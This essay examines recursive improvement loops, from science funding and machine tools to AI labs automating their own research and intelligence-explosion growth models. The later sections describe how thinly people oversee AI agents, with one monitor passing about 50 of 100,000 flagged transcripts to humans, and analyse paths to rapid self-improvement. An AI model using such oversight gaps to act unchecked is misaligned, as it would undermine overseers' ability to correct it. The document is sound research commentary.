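The best-known study of how to fund scientists is *Incentives and Creativity*, by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), which compared two ways of funding biomedical research in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, supports individual scientists for five years at a time, often renews them, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. A standard NIH grant funds a specific project for three to five years, and renewal depends more on results.

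They followed 73 scientists whom the institute appointed in the mid-1990s and 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied on standard grants. They gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the institute's scientists, and compared how the two groups' output changed over time. The appointments raised the number of papers by an estimated 39%, and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The institute's scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than their own least-cited earlier work. The increase in both hits and flops suggests that they were taking bigger risks. It would be harder to explain if the institute had simply picked people who were about to do well.

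But the institute did choose these people, and its judges may have seen promise that doesn't show up in a publication record. The institute also gives its scientists generous funding and prestige, so we can't tell from the study how much of the gain came from flexibility. And a policy that works for 73 outstanding scientists might not work for thousands of ordinary ones. Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, adds that funding people rather than projects can favour researchers who already have a reputation.

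Randomized experiments can avoid the selection problem, and peer review is an easy place to run them. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, ran one at ICLR, a large AI conference. Language models read more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews and privately sent reviewers suggestions for improving them, for instance where a comment was vague or misunderstood the paper. Of the reviewers who got suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, adding 80 words on average. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. The feedback changed how reviewers did their job, so it worked at a meta level, but the experiment doesn't show that the conference accepted better papers.

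*What if NIH had been 40% smaller?* (Azoulay, Clancy and colleagues, 2025) uses reviewers' scores for past applications to identify the grants that a smaller budget would have excluded. More than half of the drugs in the study, all approved since 2000, had a patent that cited research from at least one of those grants. A citation doesn't prove that the drug depended on the research, but the result should make funders cautious about assuming that the grants nearest the cutoff matter least.

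### Why funders learn slowly

The ICLR experiment took only months because it scored the reviews themselves. A funder that wants to know whether it chose the right research has to wait much longer. According to Williams, it can take 18 months to get from an NIH application to the money. The work then takes several years, and Crawford estimates that its importance may not be clear for 20 or 30 years. A funder can judge sooner by counting papers and citations, but research that looks slow in its first five years may be the most worth funding, so judging early risks the same short-horizon bias that made an optimizer cut its step size too soon.

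Quality is also hard to score, even for experts reading the same work. In 2021, NeurIPS, another large AI conference, sent 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 23% of those papers, and the organizers estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if they ran the review process again.

Important discoveries are rare, which makes it hard to tell a good selection method from a lucky one. Suppose one grant in 50 leads to a major discovery, and a new way of choosing grants doubles that to one in 25. A funder that makes 100 grants each way can expect two major discoveries from the old method and four from the new one. But by chance, the new method will do no better than the old one more than a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the funder would need about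 1,100 grants of each kind, and would then have to wait to see which ones led to major discoveries.

Even when a funder turns out to have chosen badly, it faces few consequences. The biochemist Katalin Karikó struggled for years to get grants for her work on messenger RNA, which later led to Covid vaccines and a Nobel Prize. Nielsen and Qiu say that nobody seriously reviewed why the system had failed her. Karikó kept going and the vaccines arrived anyway, but nobody knows how many other researchers gave up.

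Nielsen and Qiu see no process in science that makes good new institutions grow and replace poor ones. A badly run bakery, by contrast, eventually closes when it loses its customers. In one ranking of the world's research universities, the top ten stayed the same for 19 years with one exception, while the list of leading technology companies changed completely. They name the AI company DeepMind as a rare research organization that started small and became world-class because its backers kept rewarding success. Its funding still depended partly on commercial promise, which is not the same as scientific merit.

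## Tools that make better tools

Engelbart's closed loop works only if people can use what they produce to do their own work better. Lathes easily meet this condition, because machinists can use one lathe to make many of the parts for another.

### How a rough machine makes a more accurate one

A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. To cut a screw thread, the tool also has to slide along the piece at a steady rate. Around 1800 the English toolmaker Henry Maudslay built lathes that did this with a lead screw, a long screw that turns with the piece and pushes the tool along. A screw cut on one lathe could then become the lead screw of the next.

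Copying alone would make each generation of tools less accurate. If one thread on a lathe's lead screw is slightly too wide, every screw the lathe cuts will have the same fault, plus any new ones the lathe adds. Toolmakers therefore needed ways to make a machine produce parts more accurate than its own.

One way was to average the errors. A nut grips many of a screw's threads at once, so a few bad ones hardly move it. Maudslay made a screw with 50 threads to the inch and a nut 12 inches long, which gripped 600 threads. If the errors were random and the nut gave every thread equal weight, averaging would divide the typical error by the square root of 600, or about 24. Real nuts don't grip evenly, so the gain was smaller.

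For flat surfaces, Joseph Whitworth, who had worked for Maudslay, promoted a method that uses three metal plates. A worker coats one plate with dye, rubs it against another, and scrapes off the high spots until the two match. But they might match because one is a shallow dome and the other a shallow bowl. The worker therefore fits each of them to a third plate as well. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the amounts by which the plates bulge, a perfect fit between every pair requires

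*a* + *b* = 0, *a* + *c* = 0, *b* + *c* = 0

All three must be zero. Turning the plates between fittings rules out twisted shapes. The worker ends up with three flat plates without having a flat one to copy.

Length is different, because a workshop can't use its own tools alone to check that its inch is the right size. Averaging doesn't help if every thread is 0.1% too wide. Someone has to compare the screw with an outside standard, and if that standard is wrong, the shop can make consistent parts that don't fit machines made elsewhere. The standard plays much the same role as the protected level of a stack.

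A machinist is an optimizer, but her lathe isn't, because it doesn't search for anything. A better lathe makes her experiments more informative. To learn which of two spindle designs runs more smoothly, she has to make both accurately enough that machining errors don't hide the difference between the designs. Using better lathes to build better lathes speeds up her search without adding a level of optimization.

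### One industry that served many trades

In the early nineteenth century, many American textile mills and gun factories built their own machinery. By the end of the century, specialized firms made machine tools for many industries. Rosenberg's *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963) explains how these firms spread improvements from one trade to another.

His main idea was technological convergence. Guns, sewing machines and bicycles have little in common as products, but their makers all had to drill, turn, mill and grind metal. They also ran into the same problems, such as friction and worn cutting edges. A toolmaker who solved a problem for one of them could sell the solution to the rest.

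In 1861, workers at a Rhode Island gun factory were making twist drills by filing the spiral grooves by hand. Joseph Brown, of the toolmaking firm Brown & Sharpe, designed the universal milling machine to cut the grooves. It could also cut gears and many other shapes, and within about ten years the buyers included makers of sewing machines, locomotives and other machine tools. The machine tool makers could use Brown's machine to build better machines of their own.

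Rosenberg described the industry as a pool of skills and knowledge that all the trades using machines could draw on. Each customer was trying to improve its own product, while the toolmakers improved the production methods of all of them. This may also explain why good methods spread faster here than among the Indian weaving firms, where neighbouring plants learned almost nothing from the trial. A factory that buys a better milling machine gets much of the improvement with the machine, and keeps that improvement when the manager leaves.

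Thomson (2010), in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, calls machine tools indispensable to mechanized production between 1820 and 1930. He notes that economic historians tend to study whole industries and patents, while business historians study the records of individual firms. Both kinds of evidence can show how an improvement spread, but it is much harder to show how far the trades would have advanced if each had kept building its own machines.

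### Why larger markets support longer chains of tools

Making special tools is worthwhile only if people will use them enough. The economist Allyn Young wrote in *Increasing Returns and Economic Progress* (1928) that it would be wasteful to make a hammer to drive a single nail.

Suppose a bicycle factory spends $10 on labour to drill each wheel hub. For $12,000 it can buy a fixture that holds the hub in place and cuts the labour to $4. The fixture pays for itself after 2,000 hubs. Now suppose a toolmaker could spend $100,000 on a machine that makes these fixtures for $4,000 each. That saves $8,000 per fixture, so the machine pays for itself after 13 fixtures. If each factory needs one fixture, the machine isn't worth building until there are 13 factories to supply.

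Once the fixture-making machine exists, a factory can buy a fixture for $4,000 and recover the money after only 667 hubs. Smaller factories can then afford a fixture, which gives the toolmaker more customers and may justify building another machine to make the fixture-making machine. The same rule applied to the baker deciding how many months to spend on better methods, where extra users had the same effect as extra time.

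Adam Smith argued that the size of the market limits the division of labour, meaning how far people can split work into specialized jobs. Young then asked what determines the size of the market. He answered that it depends mainly on how much people can buy, which depends on how much they produce, which depends in turn on how well they have divided up the work. The division of labour therefore feeds back on itself, or as Young put it, "the division of labor depends in large part upon the division of labor". According to Sandilands (2000), Young deduced from this that growth is itself a major source of growth.

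The argument explains how chains of tools can lengthen, but not how fast. Young knew that people need time to learn new trades and to save the capital for new equipment, which slows the loop. Cheaper bicycles also bring the toolmaker little extra business if few people want another bicycle.

### Chips that help design chips

In *Technological change in ICT*, Bresnahan (2019) applied Rosenberg's ideas to computing and pointed out that in some parts of the industry the main customers are technologists. Chip design is an especially tight feedback loop, because chip designers need fast computers.

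Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and engineers drew its layout by hand. The largest AI chips now have more than 200 billion. Drawing that many at one per second, without a break, would take about 6,300 years. Engineers instead write code that describes what the circuit should do. Software translates the code into logic gates, places them, connects them with wires, and simulates the result to find mistakes.

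Deciding where to put the gates is a search problem. Short wires generally make a chip faster and reduce the power it uses, but there are far too many arrangements to try them all. In *Optimization by Simulated Annealing* (1983), Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi, who worked on computer design at IBM, described a method that became widely used:

1. Start with a random arrangement and swap two of the parts.
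2. If the total length of wire falls, keep the swap.
3. If it rises by an amount *d*, keep the swap anyway with probability e<sup>−*d*/*T*</sup>.
4. Repeat many times while slowly lowering *T*.

The program keeps a swap that adds 10 millimetres of wire about 37% of the time when *T* is 10, but only about once in 22,000 tries when *T* is 1. Accepting bad swaps early helps the program escape from mediocre arrangements that no single swap could improve.

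A faster computer can try more swaps in the same time, and the resulting layout may make the next computer faster still. The added speed gives the optimizer more trials but doesn't change its method, so it doesn't add a level.

Google tried to add a level of improvement to chip design by training a neural network on earlier chips so that it would get better at laying out new ones. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) reported that the network could arrange a chip's large blocks in under six hours, about as well as human experts or better, and Google used it for its own AI chips. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the method and found that simulated annealing and a commercial program often did better. Google's team replied that the critics had skipped the training on earlier chips and used much less computing power. This objection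 is serious because the training was the new level, so a test without it can't show whether that level helps. But Google's chip designs are secret, so outsiders can't repeat its main test.

Even with better design software, engineers could not keep up with the growth of chips. In the late 1990s the industry consortium SEMATECH estimated that the number of transistors on a chip was growing by 58% a year, while the number one engineer could design was growing by 21%. Over ten years, the first number would grow 97-fold and the second 6.7-fold, so design teams would have had to become 14 times larger if every transistor had needed fresh design work. Companies avoided some of this by reusing blocks from earlier chips. Better chips did help engineers design the next ones, but only with part of the work. The rest included building factories and deciding what the chip should do.

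### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has made small improvements at several points in the loop that produces Google's AI (Novikov, Vũ et al., *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an automatic test that scores any version. Google's Gemini language models read some earlier versions with their scores and propose edits. The system tests each new version and adds promising ones to an archive, from which it draws examples for the next round.

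This resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine, except that AlphaEvolve usually changes the engineer's program and not its own code. Google reported four results that fed back into its own computing:

- **Data centres.** A server can run out of memory while its processors sit idle, or the other way round. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to servers, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity on average.
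- **Training.** It found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications when training Gemini. That routine became 23% faster and the whole training run took 1% less time.
- **Attention.** It made a low-level routine that language models use to relate words to one another about 32% faster.
- **Chips.** It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. Google's designers checked the change and included it in a coming AI chip.

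The 23% and the 1% are consistent if the routine took up about 5% of training time, since speeding up part of a job can't save more time than that part takes. If every round of improvement saved another 1%, it would take 69 rounds to double the speed of training. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said they take months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve. Still, 0.7% is a lot of computers at Google's scale. The figures are Google's own, but they are modest, and the company had a practical reason to get them right.

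The faster training routine makes the same changes to Gemini's weights, only sooner, so it doesn't add a level. AlphaEvolve does have a small meta level, in which the language model also rewrites some of the instructions in its own prompts. In Google's tests, results got worse without it. People still chose the problems and wrote the scoring tests, and the method works only where results can be tested automatically.

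### How the laboratories measure AI-led research

Two leading AI companies have published figures on how much of their research AI now does. The figures are self-reported, and each company measures something different.

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index that measures how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as running from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

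By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting figure as 1% in March.) More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal messages and documents. The index measures how AI and people divide the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude took over many easy tasks and people kept the slow ones, the index could rise a lot without the next model arriving much sooner.

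OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month, says the company has built an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't state how often the system has to succeed.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June, total agent time had been below human time. Each researcher was also running more experiments, but OpenAI notes that it had more computing power as well. According to an AI classifier, agents were succeeding at their tasks more often, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

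Counting agent hours can be misleading. Anthropic's October study of its own workforce found that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The share of sessions that people spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% to 22% in about half a year. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced would take more than half the working week, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). It adds that Anthropic was growing quickly and restructuring at the same time, so the study can't isolate the effect of AI.

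Programmers have a formula for this problem, called Amdahl's law. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest as it was, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If writing code takes half of a project's time, making it ten times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1.8, and making it instantaneous would only raise that to 2. Anthropic said in June that it had run into this kind of limit. Claude was producing so much code that human review had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

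### Has AI doubled the pace?

The loop matters most if it makes the next model arrive sooner or turn out better. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it also published a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In it, the company reported no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. A smaller effect was still possible, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the same card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

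Outsiders had reason to be wary of Anthropic's own assessments. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the section relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that the index had grown 1.9 times as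 fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On the simplest reading, if the company now makes two years of progress in one, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra year, so AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup of 1.3 to 3 times, and the same calculation over that range gives a speedup from AI alone of about 1.2 to 2.6 times.

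This is higher than Anthropic's earlier estimates, partly because METR included models Anthropic had not yet released. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

The estimate depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a post on a little-known blog, says that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

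In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. By Amdahl's law, a 12-fold speed-up on 55% of the work would double the overall pace if the other 45% took as long as before, so both figures could be about right.

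Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. He promised a separate report from Anthropic. His motive is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR's estimate is still better evidence than a company's rating of itself. Based on that estimate, AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's work substantially, at least on tasks with clear scores.

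### Which levels people still hold

The table gives a rough division of the work of building AI models in late 2026, based on what the companies have said.

| Work | What it changes | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Running the training | The model's weights | Software |
| Writing training code and speeding it up | How fast and cheaply training runs | Largely AI, with people checking |
| Designing training methods and experiments | How training changes the weights | People and AI together |
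| Choosing problems and judging results | Which methods the researchers pursue | Mostly people |
| Setting goals and deciding on release | What counts as a better model | People |

Directing an agent is not necessarily higher-level work. A researcher who tells an agent to fix a bug is still working on the code itself, like an investor who calls a bakery to ask for less salt in the bread. She moves up a level when she changes how the agent looks for bugs or how the team decides which experiments to run.

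AI has made the least progress on the work in the last two rows. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. According to McCandlish at Anthropic, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

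The division may not last. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part at Anthropic. It also found no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

People can also keep the final say while seeing less and less of the work. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Mint reports that one of the company's monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 of their transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

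## What extra levels do to growth

The speedup from a stack depends more on how its levels connect and how quickly improvements get harder to find than on how many levels it has. The arithmetic is simplest if improvements never get harder to find.

### When each level sets the speed of the one below

Suppose a workshop makes one lathe a day, and each year a manager raises its output by one lathe a day. After *t* years the output is 1 + *t*. Now suppose an owner also raises the manager's speed by one each year. The speed is then 1 + *t*, and adding it up over time gives an output of

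1 + *t* + *t*²/2

An investor who speeds up the owner in the same way adds *t*³/6, and each further level adds a similar term. The table shows the workshop's daily output.

| Levels above the workshop | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| Two | 2.5 | 18.5 | 61 |
| Three | 2.67 | 39.3 | 228 |
| Eight | 2.72 | 138 | 7,331 |
| Endless | 2.72 | 148 | 22,026 |

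Higher levels take time to matter, as they did for the baker with 60 months. In the first year the third level adds 0.17, and all the levels above it together add about 0.05. By the fifth year the fourth and fifth levels each add 26, more than any other level.

With a fixed number of levels, percentage growth always slows. The workshop with three levels above it grows at 47% a year after five years and 6% after fifty. Only the endless stack keeps growing at the same percentage rate, because its terms add up to e<sup>*t*</sup>.

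A closed loop gives the same result as an endless stack, which nobody can build. Suppose the workshop uses its own lathes to expand, so that the speed at which output grows always equals the output. The output is then e<sup>*t*</sup>, or about 148 after five years.

The loop has to be strong, though. If only a tenth of the output feeds back, the workshop makes 1.65 lathes a day after five years, compared with 6 under a single manager who never improves. The weak loop takes 36 years to overtake that manager and about 128 years to overtake the stack of three levels.

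### When a level sets the growth rate

A manager may instead raise output by a percentage, as the bakery's manager did when she doubled the success rate of the baker's trials. If output is *x* and the growth rate is *g*, then *x* grows at a speed of *g* times *x*. With *g* fixed at 1, one level is enough to make output grow as e<sup>*t*</sup>.

If somebody also improves the growth rate steadily, so that *g* = 1 + *t*, the result is much larger. The growth rate is the slope of the logarithm of *x*, so adding up *g* over time gives that logarithm, and

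*x* = exp(*t* + *t*²/2)

After five years this is e<sup>17.5</sup>, or about 40 million, instead of 148. One more level, which makes the growth rate rise faster and faster, would give about 44 quadrillion.

A closed loop can do this as well. If the growth rate rises in proportion to output, output after *t* years is 1/(1 − *t*). It doubles in six months, reaches 10 after about eleven months, and becomes infinite at the end of the first year. No real workshop can produce infinite output, so at least one assumption would have to fail before then.

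Whether a stack's gains add or compound therefore matters far more than whether it has three levels or four. The hospital that illustrated Engelbart's scheme added a few patients a day each year, so the table above applies to it. The larger numbers apply to an optimizer that doubles the success rate of every future trial, as long as there is something left to find.

### Why steady growth takes more and more research

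A constant number of researchers would give constant percentage growth if ideas stayed equally easy to find. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by measuring research productivity, which is the rate of improvement divided by the research effort spent on it.

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. By the time of the study, keeping that up took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. Across the American economy, research effort had risen about 23-fold since the 1930s while growth had slowed, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of about 41, or roughly 5% a year. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same pace.

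The figure for the whole economy could partly reflect researchers spreading out over more kinds of product, so it helps to look at products individually. The four economists found that research productivity had fallen for crop yields and medicines as well as chips.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an article on models of innovation, gives one reason this might happen. Every invention combines older ideas and can become part of further combinations. Starting with 100 ideas, an inventor can make 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs are useful, that gives 49 new ideas, and trying all the new pairs these make possible gives another 61. Growth looks modest for several rounds and then explodes. By the sixth round there are 153 million untested pairs, and at $1 million a test, the whole output of the United States in 2020 would have paid for 21 million tests. From then on, money limits growth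 far more than the supply of ideas does.

Finding something better than the current best also gets harder. Suppose the quality of new combinations follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An inventor whose best so far is 0 needs two tries on average to beat it. With a best of 1 she needs about six, and with a best of 5 she needs more than 3 million. The economist Charles Jones showed in 2021 that the growth in the number of combinations and the growing difficulty of beating the best one can cancel out, leaving steady exponential growth. But in his model, inventors use no resources to sort through the possibilities, only to develop the promising ones. If sorting also takes resources, growth slows.

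### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

An AI system that does AI research creates a closed loop with diminishing returns. Better AI adds to the research effort, but each improvement takes more effort to find than the last.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Yudkowsky (2013) treated this as an open question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He argued that the answer depends mainly on the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much thinking power a system gains by using the thinking power it has to improve itself.

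He introduced the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron that split a uranium atom released others, which could split more atoms. Physicists write *k* for the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to in the next round. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. In Chicago *k* was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. Without the delay, the same *k* would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. The speed of growth depends on how long each round takes as well as on the gain from it, and research has long delays too.

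Yudkowsky didn't claim that AI works like uranium. He used *k* to sort three views of what AI that improves itself would do:

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** In many search problems, performance rises only with the logarithm of effort. A system that spends a million units of effort on itself might gain about 14 units of ability, and reinvesting those would add almost nothing.
- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** The world economy already reinvests what it produces and grows exponentially. AI would gradually raise the growth rate, and no single system would pull far ahead. Yudkowsky attributed this view, with some caution, to the economist Robin Hanson.
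- **Explosion (*k* well above 1, with short delays).** People have never been able to use their inventions to enlarge or speed up their own brains. AI can rewrite its own software or run on more computers, so its growth could be much faster than anything in human history.

Yudkowsky leaned towards an explosion, partly because of human evolution. The later steps towards the modern brain did not take exponentially more natural selection than the earlier ones, which suggests that brains like ours were not close to the point where further improvement becomes hopelessly difficult. He admitted that his short version of this argument was greatly oversimplified. Even the full version shows only how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains. That may be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI researchers to improve software they have already spent years refining. His more lasting contribution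 was to ask for growth models that evidence could contradict.

### One number that separates the cases

Researchers at Forethought, an organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, have since built such models. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked whether progress would speed up or slow down if AI could do all the research on AI software and the number of chips stayed fixed.

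In their simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Each later doubling is shorter still, and an unlimited number of them would fit into the first eight months. The tipping point between slowing down and speeding up is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

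Eth and Davidson sum this up in a number, *r*, the number of times capability doubles when cumulative research doubles. Cumulative research is all the research done so far. By this definition, doubling capability once means multiplying cumulative research by 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>, so each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much new work as the one before. But capability has also doubled, so the AI does the work twice as fast. Dividing by 2 gives

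time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2<sup>(1/*r* − 1)</sup>

The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| *r* | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 54 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 months |
| 1 | The same time | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 2.7 months |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as capable. With *r* at 1.2, an unlimited number of doublings would take just over nine months, so the formula must eventually stop applying. Eth and Davidson expect *r* to fall as software approaches the best that a fixed number of chips could run. They see no good reason for that limit to be only slightly above human ability.

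Growth that eventually fizzles can still be large at first. With *r* at 0.8, the first year would still contain almost seven doublings, a gain of about a hundredfold. The size of the gain depends heavily on how fast progress is when the loop closes.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* from the period when people did the research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In about four decades, chip density doubled roughly 20 times while research effort doubled about four times, so *r* was around 5. Bloom and his co-authors found that research productivity in chips fell 18-fold over the same period. Both can be true because research productivity falls whenever ideas get harder to find at all, while a closed loop slows down only if they get harder to find faster than the loop adds research effort. The chip industry did not explode, because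 better chips sped up only part of its work.

For the American economy as a whole, *r* was well below 1, because research effort grew by about 4% a year while productivity grew by only 1% or 2%. A closed loop would accelerate if AI software is more like chips, and slow down if it is more like the whole economy.

Eth and Davidson report these estimates from Epoch AI for fields closer to AI:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
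|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning problems) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error from limited data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles of a standard kind | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson put the most weight on image recognition, where the likely range for *r* is 0.8 to 2.4. That range assumes that the number of people publishing in the field is a good measure of research effort. It covers only efficiency, measured by how much computing it takes to train a system, whereas the example with the papers depended on how much it takes to run one. They thought that new abilities and better ways of using a trained model could each double *r*, and their best guess for AI software was between 1 and 4.

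A sequel, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), was more cautious. Davidson and Houlden adjusted the historical evidence to account for AI research needing computing power as well as thought. When both have been growing, some of the progress attributed to extra researchers comes from extra chips. If thinking accounted for half of the progress, for example, an estimate of 2.4 would fall to 1.2. They also allowed for AI getting smarter over time. They settled on a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and judged that progress would probably (about 60%) speed up, at least at first.

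At the bottom of that range, each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last, and at the top it would take 0.6 times as long. So the evidence hardly narrows down the outcome, and a median slightly above 1 is a weak reason to expect an explosion.

Their formula also accounts for researchers working at the same time and duplicating one another's efforts, by multiplying the exponent by a number *p* to give 2<sup>*p*(1/*r* − 1)</sup>. If *p* is one half, an *r* of 1.2 shortens each doubling by 6% instead of 11%. Duplication makes the loop accelerate more slowly, but it still accelerates whenever *r* is above 1.

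### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden then simulated what would happen once AI could replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They kept the number of chips fixed and drew three uncertain quantities at random in each simulation: *r*, the initial speed-up in software progress (between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8), and the distance to the limits of software (between 6 and 16 tenfold gains in efficiency). In the model, *r* falls a little with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit.

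The simulations gave about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. The chances of fitting these amounts into four months were about 40% and 10%. A "year of progress" is how much AI has recently improved per year from better software and more computing combined. Davidson and Houlden assumed that each had contributed half, so achieving three years of progress through software alone would take six years' worth of software progress.

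The first of those results depends more on the initial speed-up than on the feedback. At 8 times the old pace, six years of software progress takes nine months even if the pace never rises again. Ten years of overall progress requires 20 years of software progress, which would take two and a half years at that constant pace, so that result does depend on the loop accelerating. Doubt that automation would give an eightfold boost at the start is therefore a reason to doubt the three-year result too, whatever one thinks of *r*.

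Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers. The estimate of how far software can improve before reaching its limits involves the most guesswork. Their forecast falls between two others. Yudkowsky's allowed for an explosion within days or even seconds, while Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that an explosion would last beyond a single tenfold gain in efficiency.

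### How one slow step limits the rest

All these formulas represent AI research as a single activity that gets easier or harder as a whole. Real research has many steps, and AI may improve some of them much more than others.

Suppose training a model involves two jobs, each taking 50 hours on a company's computers. AI keeps doubling the efficiency of one job but can't improve the other.

| Doublings in the efficiency of the first job | Hours for the first job | Hours for both | Overall gain |
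|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 25 | 75 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 56.25 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 50.05 | 2 |

By Amdahl's law, the whole process can never get more than twice as efficient. If AI needs better overall efficiency to become a better researcher, this cap also limits the loop, and its progress on the first job will soon slow down, however high *r* was at the start.

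Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this a growth spurt in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They think AI is very likely to help with some parts of model training more than others, so spurts are likely too. A low limit on possible improvement can also end a spurt. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

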